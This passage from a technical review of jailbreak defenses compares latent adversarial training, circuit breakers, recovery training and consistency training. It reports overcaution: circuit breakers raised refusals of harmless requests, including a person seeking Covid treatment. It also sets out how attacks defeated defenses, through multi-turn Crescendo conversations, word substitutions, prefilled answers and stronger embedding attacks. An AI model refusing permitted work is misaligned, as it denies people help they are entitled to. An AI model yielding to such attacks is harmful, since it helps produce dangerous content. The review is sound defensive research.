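| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 88.7% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The Mistral models allow an unusually clean comparison because those trained with ReFAT and with refusal training used the same data and had the same over-refusal rate on XSTest and the same MMLU score. But ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate by half and GCG's by more than two thirds. This is good evidence that training against attacks inside the network can add robustness without changing the data. Both models were also trained on other XSTest examples, so over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of harmless requests.

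Yu and colleagues tested their method on the same four attacks that had suggested it. They never trained on the prompts from those attacks, but a fifth attack that worked differently would be a fairer test of generalization. They also found that some GCG suffixes still worked on the trained Llama-3 by getting it to answer in Italian or in colloquial English. They attribute this to the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal feature, which were written in a very different style, and recommend more diverse instructions. The choice of data therefore still limits the method, although it was supposed to depend less on data.

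### Why embedding perturbations might help

It isn't obvious that resisting shifted embeddings, which match no actual words, should help against prompts made of words. Fu and Wang analyze this question in the kind of one-layer linear model that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length, which reads $N$ worked examples. They add an embedding matrix $W$ and train the model against perturbations of size $\epsilon$ after the embedding. Then they let an attacker shift $M$ of the original examples by up to $\rho$. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most

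$$O\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given $W$, a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, so training against attacks inside the network improves the guarantee against attacks on the input.

The size of the effect depends on scale, as in the linear example. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, an $\epsilon$ of 1 halves the first term, but an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 lowers it by only about six parts in a million. The second term never disappears. Training with a different $\epsilon$ can also change $W$. The theorem shows how embedding perturbations could help, but it doesn't explain the large improvements in real models.

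Fu and Wang also derive a new method from the bound, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values so that none are very large or very small. They compared it with CAT on six models and six attacks. CAT cut PAIR's success rate on every model, from 56% to 12% on Mistral 7B and from 46% to 15% on Qwen2.5 7B.

The improvement on Mistral came with a large drop in usefulness, which Fu and Wang measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. CAT reduced this rate from 91% to 16%, and ER-CAT reduced it to 29%. Qwen's rate fell less, from 91% to 77% with CAT. Mistral's resistance to PAIR may therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability or willingness to answer.

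ER-CAT balanced safety and usefulness better than CAT on some models, but its new singular-value penalty may not be the reason. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve more usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty also had little consistent effect. Comparing the two methods with equal safety weights would show whether the penalty matters.

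### Choosing the layer and the size

If the adversary perturbs a layer too close to the output, it can produce the harmful words almost directly, and the model learns little about recognizing harmful requests. If the layer is too close to the input, the adversary may miss the more abstract features that different attacks share. Casper and colleagues got their best text results from early layers, the third of 24 and the fourth of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) introduces a fine-tuning method that perturbs hidden representations layer by layer, and reports better robustness without a loss of general ability. None of these studies offers a way to pick the layer in advance.

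The right perturbation size is just as uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. In their experiments with Gemma, larger perturbations generally made the model more robust but less useful, and some settings made it useless. Perturbations of unlimited size broke every model they trained. Because activations vary widely in scale, Casper and colleagues tried measuring perturbation size relative to each neuron's normal range, but saw no clear benefit.

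Developers therefore have to find these settings by trial and error, which can undermine a claim of generalization because any attack family used in the trials is not strictly unseen. Casper and colleagues chose layers partly by how robust the resulting models were, and Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT on small subsets of HarmBench.

### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

A ball of radius $\epsilon$ includes directions that no jailbreak would follow, while a single refusal feature may miss some that jailbreaks do use. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) covers a range between these two by simulating the activations of successful jailbreaks, without using any jailbreak prompts.

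The method starts from harmful requests that the model refuses. The inner step searches for directions that move the model's activations on these requests into states resembling those of a jailbroken model. It does this without labeled examples, which earlier work suggests is feasible. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, some perturbations trained only to cause large changes in later layers overrode safety training. The outer step trains a steering field, a rule that assigns a push to each internal state. The field is trained to push simulated jailbreaks back toward refusal and to leave harmless requests unchanged.

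This defense adjusts the model's activations while it runs, unlike CAT or ReFAT. Across three models and six families of jailbreaks, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupied, which suggests that better simulations made the defense more effective.

That measurement of overlap is valuable because it tests the approach's central assumption, that perturbations inside the network resemble what real attacks do. But it can only include jailbreaks that someone has already collected. A new family of jailbreaks might move the activations into regions the simulations didn't cover, as the Italian and colloquial answers did for ReFAT.

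## Do circuit breakers stop attacks they were never shown?

Developers train circuit breakers on harmful answers, so they don't need to simulate any attacks. In the first tests, circuit breakers stopped most single-prompt attacks, including ones that looked nothing like the training data. They have done much worse against conversations that lead gradually to a harmful answer. In two studies, such attacks succeeded more than half the time.

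### Covering answers instead of prompts

Zou and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't have to foresee the prompts attackers will use. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a harmful answer token by token, passing through a sequence of internal states.
2. Those states do not depend on which attack led to the answer.
3. Developers can therefore block the states by training on harmful answers alone.
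4. An attacker has to keep control at every step of the answer, so the defense gets many chances to interrupt it.

On this view, a developer needs to cover only "a well defined set of such outputs."

The hope is that answers with similar content produce similar internal states, so that a few thousand examples can represent the rest. Nobody can list all the harmful answers, just as nobody can list all the attack prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, compared with $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the advantage can't come from having fewer answers than prompts to cover.

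The second step is also an empirical claim, and it is doubtful. A language model computes its state at each token of an answer from everything that came before, including the prompt. The argument works only if $h(c, r)$, the states at the tokens of an answer $r$ after a context $c$, stays roughly the same whatever $c$ is. If it varies a lot, the developer has to cover combinations of contexts and answers, and the problem of unforeseen prompts returns.

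### Representation rerouting step by step

The version of circuit breaking that Zou and colleagues tested most is called representation rerouting. It uses two datasets:

- The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers in many categories, written by a language model without refusal training. Zou and colleagues removed examples whose wording was too close to the test requests in HarmBench.
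- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and the harmless prompts of XSTest. For Llama-3, it also contains refusals.

Llama-3 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so a harmful request in the training text tends to trigger a refusal instead of the internal states that training is supposed to block. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept the harmful answers.

Each training step $t$, out of a total of $T$, then goes like this:

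1. Draw some examples from each dataset.
2. Run them through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, and record the activations at layers 10 and 20.
3. For harmful text, compute the rerouting loss from the original activations $u$ and the new ones $v$:
$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\; \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$
4. For retain-set text, compute the retain loss, which is the distance between the original activations and the new ones: $\mathcal{L}_r = \|u - v\|$.
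5. Combine the two and update the model to reduce the total:
$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For example, let the original state be $u = (1, 0)$. If the new state is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the rerouting loss is 0.8. If it is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the original, the loss is 0. A state of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ has a cosine of −0.6, which the cutoff turns into 0, so moving the state past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. A state of $(8, 6)$ gives 0.8 again, because only the direction matters. The model therefore can't reduce this loss by rescaling its activations, as it can when trained against perturbations of a fixed size.

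The changing weights emphasize disruption early in training and repair later. With the settings for Llama-3 ($\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$), the rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The run takes 20 minutes on one data-center chip.

The loss pushes the new state away from its original direction but doesn't specify where it should go, so a circuit-broken model often produces gibberish where an ordinary model would politely decline. If harmless text had the state $(0, 1)$, rerouting a harmful state there would also bring the rerouting loss to zero. The loss doesn't rule out such a collision, although one is unlikely to occur by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions.

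Zou and colleagues checked that training had the intended effect on these states. They gave the model the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The directions of the two models' activations diverged sharply from layer 10 on, before the model had generated any tokens. In a similar test on Mistral, they disguised the spelling of the key word, and the main change came only after the model had started generating.

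### Results against single prompts

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two small open models using HarmBench and checked the automatic judge's decisions by hand. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 0% | 77.4% | 6.8% |
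| AutoDAN | 3.7% | 0% | 93.4% | 0% |
| TAP, transferred | 17.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 17.5% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Translation | 19.3% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 7.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimized embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Shifted hidden activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

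The models lost almost no ability. On MT-Bench, Llama-3's score went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53. The average score on six exam-style benchmarks fell by half a point for Llama-3 and stayed the same for Mistral.

This is impressive breadth for a method that trained on none of these attacks, although its tuning used HarmBench attack cases, so not every family was strictly unseen. The largest improvement against text attacks on Llama-3 was on prefilled answers. These are also the attack most like the training data, because a harmful answer without its request is close to what an attacker supplies when prefilling. The test used generic openings, and Zou and colleagues note that more specific ones can make the attack work better.

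PAIR remained the most successful text attack on both models. It succeeded about five or six times as often as a plain request, compared with about four times as often on R2D2. Circuit breakers also have difficulty with prompts rewritten by an attacker model, even though the method is meant not to depend on a prompt's wording.

The image results are better evidence for the output-coverage argument. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to a model that accepts images by training it on harmful answers to ordinary images, then attacked it by optimizing an image's pixels. Averaged over seven kinds of harm, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on the original model and 14% of the time on the model with circuit breakers. In another test, they forced a model to begin its reply with a call to a software tool, and circuit breakers reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. In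 both cases they had added suitable examples to the two datasets, but no optimized images or forced calls.

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal states. The only attack in the table that succeeded on it was the one on the embeddings, with a success rate of 7.9%. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) later tested Cygnet with up to 6,000 random variations of each request. This succeeded on 5% of requests, and on well over half when the researchers also changed the system prompt (the instructions given to the model before the conversation).

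A defense can raise the number of attempts an attacker needs by a fixed factor, or it can slow the rate at which success grows with more attempts. Slowing the growth helps more against a patient attacker. Hughes, one of the Best-of-N researchers, observed in an online comment that circuit breaking somewhat changed the rate of growth. In earlier work, adversarial training on many-shot jailbreaks had not done so. This slightly favors circuit breaking's objective, but the two results come from different attacks.

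### How much depends on the training data

The output-coverage argument is mostly about which data a developer needs, so the effect of changing the data matters. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3, each on one category of harm, then tested every version on all six categories and averaged the results over six attacks.

| Harm in the training data | Same category | Best other category | Worst other category |
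|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 1.6% | 20.6% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 0.8% | 41.3% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 0.8% | 33.9% |
| Harassment | 0% | 12.4% | 43.2% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 28.0% | 80.1% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 32.9% | 73.3% |

When circuit breakers were trained only on answers about cybercrime, 80% of attacks asking for misinformation still succeeded. Training on broad categories protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones, but training on any other category left the success rate of attacks on chemical and biological topics at 20% or more. Circuit breakers therefore also depend on data coverage, but they need to cover kinds of harm, which a developer can list more easily than attacks. On Mistral the problem was milder, and protection carried over fairly well between categories.

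Other changes to the data mattered about as much as changes to the loss. The full method had an average attack success rate of 2.5% on Llama-3 in these tests:

- Leaving out the training text that gets past the model's refusals raised the rate to 5.8%.
- Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered the rate to 0.6%, but the model became worse at conversation.
- Replacing the cosine loss with one that moves each harmful state toward a random direction raised the rate to 9.7%. Two other losses did not train successfully at all.

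On Mistral, a loss borrowed from RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, was more robust than the cosine loss, with an attack success rate of 2.8% compared with 7.0%. The cosine loss preserved more of the model's ability, with an MT-Bench score of 7.5 compared with 7.1.

Zou and colleagues also used the same data, without rerouting, to train probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations at each token of the answer and stop the model if the activations look harmful. They set the probes' thresholds so that the over-refusal rate was about the same as with circuit breakers. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate on Llama-3 fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the better of two probes and to 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, it fell from 80.6% to 14.3% with the better probe and to 11.2% with rerouting.

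The probe therefore achieved 87% of the reduction on Llama-3 and 96% on Mistral without changing the model's weights. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on harmful answers and checking internal states throughout the reply. But the attackers in this test did not know about the probe or try to get around it, so its results are probably too favorable.

### Harmless requests

Circuit breakers also increased over-refusal. Zou and colleagues tested the models on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

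The increase is much larger on harmless requests that sound suspicious. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. In an online discussion of the post, one participant gave the example of the model refusing a person with Covid who asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law." Another replied that the model must be doing more than matching words, because it also rejected French translations of harmful requests and harmful requests with no obvious warning words.

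A model may recognize harmful meaning better than before and also refuse more often when certain words appear. If so, some of the fall in attack success comes from the extra refusals, and the WildChat figures understate how much, because few ordinary requests are borderline. XSTest can't resolve this because its prompts were part of the retain set.

### Attacks on the embeddings

The embedding attack in the results above optimizes input vectors instead of words. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, ran a stronger version that succeeded on 100% of requests on both models, where Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% and 15.7%.

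So the original figures were low because the search was weak. The model could still produce harmful answers along a path that training had not blocked. This contradicts the idea that circuit breakers remove this ability, at least when an attacker can choose any internal starting point.

This result is much weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks. Schwinn and Geisler caution that the threat is unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can submit only text, and Zou and colleagues had described it the same way. The attack also breaks other models, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than the alternatives. Anyone can run the attack on a model with public weights, but they could also fine-tune the refusals away. Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for their help with the study, so the re-evaluation was at least partly cooperative.

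Attacks made of real tokens can also succeed more often than the original tests suggested. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) changed the objective that the GCG attack optimizes, which raised its success rate against a Llama-3 model protected by circuit breakers from 2% to 23%.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but the output-coverage argument also applies to longer ones. If the internal states behind a harmful answer didn't depend on how the attacker elicited it, a long conversation would trigger the circuit breakers just as a single prompt does.

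In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers use a chat window to attack Llama-3 protected by circuit breakers. Up to three testers had 30 minutes each for each of 240 harmful requests, and they succeeded on 51.7%. Six automated single-turn attacks succeeded on 8.3%, counting a request if any of the six worked. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4%.

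Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. People had several turns, but they also had judgment and could change their approach when something failed. About 92% of the successful attacks across all the defenses in the study took more than one turn, so the extra turns probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

Several testers reported that certain words turned the model's replies into gibberish, even on harmless topics. For example, the reply to a general question about what doctors do could fail once it mentioned disease. The same testers often got past the defense by substituting other terms for those words. Circuit breakers evidently responded partly to vocabulary, not only to the harmful process they are supposed to target.

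Automated conversations can test circuit breakers without relying on human ingenuity. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used Crescendo, in which an attacker model starts with innocent questions and builds on the target's replies. They ran 20 attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attack. Overall, 64.2% of attacks succeeded on the original Llama-3 and 54.2% succeeded with circuit breakers.

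| Goal (a selection) | Llama-3 8B | with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an incendiary weapon | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Promotion of self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Drug synthesis | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| A phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Illegal firearm modification | 52.9% | 62.5% |

The drop on the incendiary weapon is large, but most of the other differences could easily be due to chance with so few attacks. Even the overall difference has a margin of error of about ten points. Many of the rates aren't multiples of 5%, so the count evidently excludes some of the 20 attacks per goal. The automatic judge also disagreed with the researchers in some cases. The 54.2% figure is a rough estimate, but only a very large error would bring it near the 3.8% average for single prompts.

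### Why a conversation changes the internal states

Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's activations. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the activations behind harmful answers in the circuit breaker set from those behind ordinary answers in the retain set. It correctly classified more than 99% of new single-turn examples. They then applied it to five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had carried out by hand to make sure the answers were harmful.

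In each case the researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. As they included more turns, the classifier labeled a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop after just one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share rose again. Since the answer's wording stayed the same, the context must have changed the model's internal representations of it.

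This is direct evidence against the claim that the states don't depend on the attack. To see how this dependence defeats the training, suppose a harmful answer has the state $(1, 0)$ after a direct request but $(0.2, 0.98)$ after a long, innocent-looking conversation, and that ordinary text has states close to $(0, 1)$. The rerouting loss moves the first state away from $(1, 0)$. The retain loss keeps the states of ordinary text in place, so it also tends to preserve the nearby state at $(0.2, 0.98)$.

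Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted an entire conversation into a single user message and got almost the same activations and result, so the number of turns may not be what matters. Hiding the model's earlier replies sometimes made the classifier rate the final answer as more harmful, and sometimes made little difference. A defense would therefore need to handle the content of a long context, however the attacker divides it into messages.

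Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up some other difference between long conversations and the short training examples. They also examined only successful attacks, so they can't say whether failed ones looked different inside the model.

*D-Judge* (2026) later found a smaller weakness when it tested five automated multi-turn attacks on Llama-3 using HarmBench requests. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of every attack, reducing the average from 45.6% to 17.0%. Differences in attacks, goals and judges could contribute to the gap between 17.0% and the earlier 54.2%. Circuit breakers give some protection in conversations, but less than against single prompts, and the amount depends heavily on the test.

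*D-Judge*'s own defense rewrites the model's replies without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's automatic judge gives less useful feedback. Adding it to circuit breakers lowered the rate to 3.0%. The defense is likely to help mainly against attackers who rely on such a judge, since a person reading the replies would not need one.

### Later losses on internal states

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several changes to the loss. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that the rerouting loss neither separates harmful states from harmless ones nor gathers the harmful ones together. Its replacement is a triplet loss, which compares the new state $v$ with the original state $u$ and with a target $p$:

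$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; d(v, p) - d(v, u) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the new state is closer to the target than to its old position by at least $m$. A similar term applies to harmless text.

The two losses differ in the earlier example, with $u = (1, 0)$, $p = (0, 1)$, $m = 0.5$ and straight-line distance. A new state of $(0, -1)$ is at right angles to the original, so the rerouting loss is 0. Its distance is 2 from the target and about 1.41 from the original, so the triplet loss is about 1.09. The triplet loss reaches 0 if the state moves to the target. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* shows that the rerouting loss and the loss of RepBend, another successor, are both simplified special cases of the triplet loss. RepBend's loss gathers harmful states together but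 does not explicitly separate them from harmless ones.

Circuit breakers are still a standard baseline. *JPU* (2026), which combines jailbreak defense with unlearning, compares against them. It uses a method that changes the objective but also returns to broad attack data, with about 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six attack methods.

A triplet loss could separate harmful and harmless states more cleanly, but it would do little against conversations like the five that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, in which the model already represented the harmful answer as mostly harmless. To stop such attacks, developers would probably have to choose long, innocent-looking conversations that end in harmful answers and train on those answers.

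## Which other changes to the training objective help?

Developers can also change which answers training rewards, without specifying the hidden states that produce them. They can train a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, to answer a disguised request as it would the same request stated plainly, to follow the more trusted of two conflicting instructions, or to reason about a written policy before answering. The first three methods have reduced the success of some attacks that were absent from training. But these methods usually add new training data, and in several experiments that data could explain much of the gain.

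### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Ordinary refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize." They then started the answers of the base model, which has had no refusal training, with "I apologize, but I cannot," and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than a few opening words.

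The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model will almost never give the answer on its own, but if an attacker supplies the first token, it will complete the answer 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models on harmful answers and found that their predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. When given five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

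They trace the problem to how developers collect training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what follows a harmful opening.

### Training on recovery

Qi and colleagues' remedy is the recovery example, which consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The loss is

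$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term penalizes a low probability of refusing after a harmful start. The second preserves the original model's answers $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$. The length $k$ of the harmful start was 0 half the time, which gives a plain refusal example, and otherwise random from 1 to 100. Training used $\alpha = 0.2$ and only 256 harmful requests, with harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of the model.

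| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Original | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In the last attack, the attacker samples many answers with different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one. Neither this attack nor GCG was in the training data. Both often work by getting the model past its usual opening, so it makes sense that training on recovery would help. The model lost little quality on a test of everyday instructions, although that test doesn't measure over-refusal.

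The method applies the ordinary refusal loss to unusual text, so it changes the data as much as the objective. The table compares the trained model with the original, not with one trained on the same 256 requests and refusals without harmful openings, so some of the improvement may come from the additional refusals.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a different group, tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with this method and found clear limits. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the original refused at most 1.3%. But AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests to the trained model, compared with 92% for the original. On Llama 2, the method improved robustness to adversarial prompts but increased over-refusal. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut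 the trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from 90% to 10%.

Newer methods have made refusals deeper without solving the problem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that prefilled answers succeeded 44.5% of the time on Qwen3 8B with its method, compared with 69% to 73% for existing methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in a planned order, called a curriculum. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, this suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and it made models more robust to prefilled answers. The depth of a refusal may therefore depend on how developers schedule training as well as on the examples they choose.

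### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also designed a new loss for a different threat, in which a customer fine-tunes a model and destroys its refusals. For training text $y$ and the original model $p_0$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

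This objective multiplies the ordinary training signal at token $t$ by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is $2\sigma(-4) \approx 0.04$, so learning at that token nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.90$, and learning continues almost as normal. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

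After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 88.9% of harmful requests. With the new loss and the same examples, it answered 4.6%. The second run also raised the learning rate gradually at the start, but the new loss caused most of the improvement. Llama 2 answered 29.1% of harmful requests with the new loss alone and 89.4% with the gradual start alone.

The result was different for one harmless dataset of conversation summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning on it raised the rate to 23.4%, a gradual start alone kept it to 3.8%, and the new loss with a gradual start kept it to 3.2%. The gradual start therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The new loss protects a model only when the developer controls the fine-tuning, and these experiments don't show whether it would help against jailbreak prompts.

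### Answering the wrapped prompt like the plain one

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, a clean one and a wrapped one that adds a role, a story or other distracting text, and trains the model to treat the second like the first. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. They also applied them to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, which provides a harmless example:

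- The clean prompt asks what 2 + 2 is and offers two options, (A) 4 and (B) 5.
- The wrapped prompt asks the same question after a sentence saying that a math expert usually answers (B).

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer $y$ more likely after the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

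If the model answers (A) to the clean prompt but gives (A) a probability of 0.3 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11.

Activation consistency training (ACT) is an exception among the methods here, since it does act on hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

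Here $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ comes from the original model. The average covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the example, these are the question and its options. If the final token has the state $(1, 0)$ in the clean prompt and $(0.4, 0.8)$ in the wrapped one, it contributes $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$ to the average. Unlike circuit breakers, ACT gives each state a specific target.

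For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model already refuses. Developers don't have to write refusals, but they need a collection of jailbreaks to wrap the requests in. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

They compared both methods with two alternatives. One used BCT's loss with answers from the previous generation of model. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They used the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. In the table, the first two columns of figures are attack success rates on two test sets, and the last two are the shares of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that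 each model answered.

| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| with older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| with DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| with BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| with ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
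| with older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| with DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| with BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| with ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Most of BCT's protection seems to come from data coverage. It uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and training on refusals from an older model also worked well. Irpan and colleagues note that BCT amounts to adding wrapped versions of existing refusal examples. Using the model's own answers reduced over-refusal on Gemma, but on Gemini the older model's answers did better.

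The choice of objective mainly affected the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. DPO also trains the model away from the jailbroken answer, which made Gemma more robust than BCT did but less willing to answer harmless requests. ACT barely increased over-refusal on Gemma, but it also stopped far fewer attacks. The two harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

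None of these figures isolates generalization to new jailbreaks, because the tests also included jailbreaks used in training and Irpan and colleagues did not report the two groups separately.

### The same prompts with a different target

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared BCT and ACT on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Both methods used the same prompt pairs, made from about 100 harmful requests per model and rewrites of them in the style of PAIR. The only additional data BCT used were the original model's responses to the clean prompts, which its loss needs as targets. Differences in the two methods' results are therefore good evidence about the effect of the objective.

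On new requests with fixed jailbreaks, ACT kept the attack success rate at 4% or below on four of the five models. BCT reached 0% on two models but let more attacks succeed on the other three. This reverses Irpan and colleagues' ranking. On most models, ACT also held up better against attackers trained to beat each defense.

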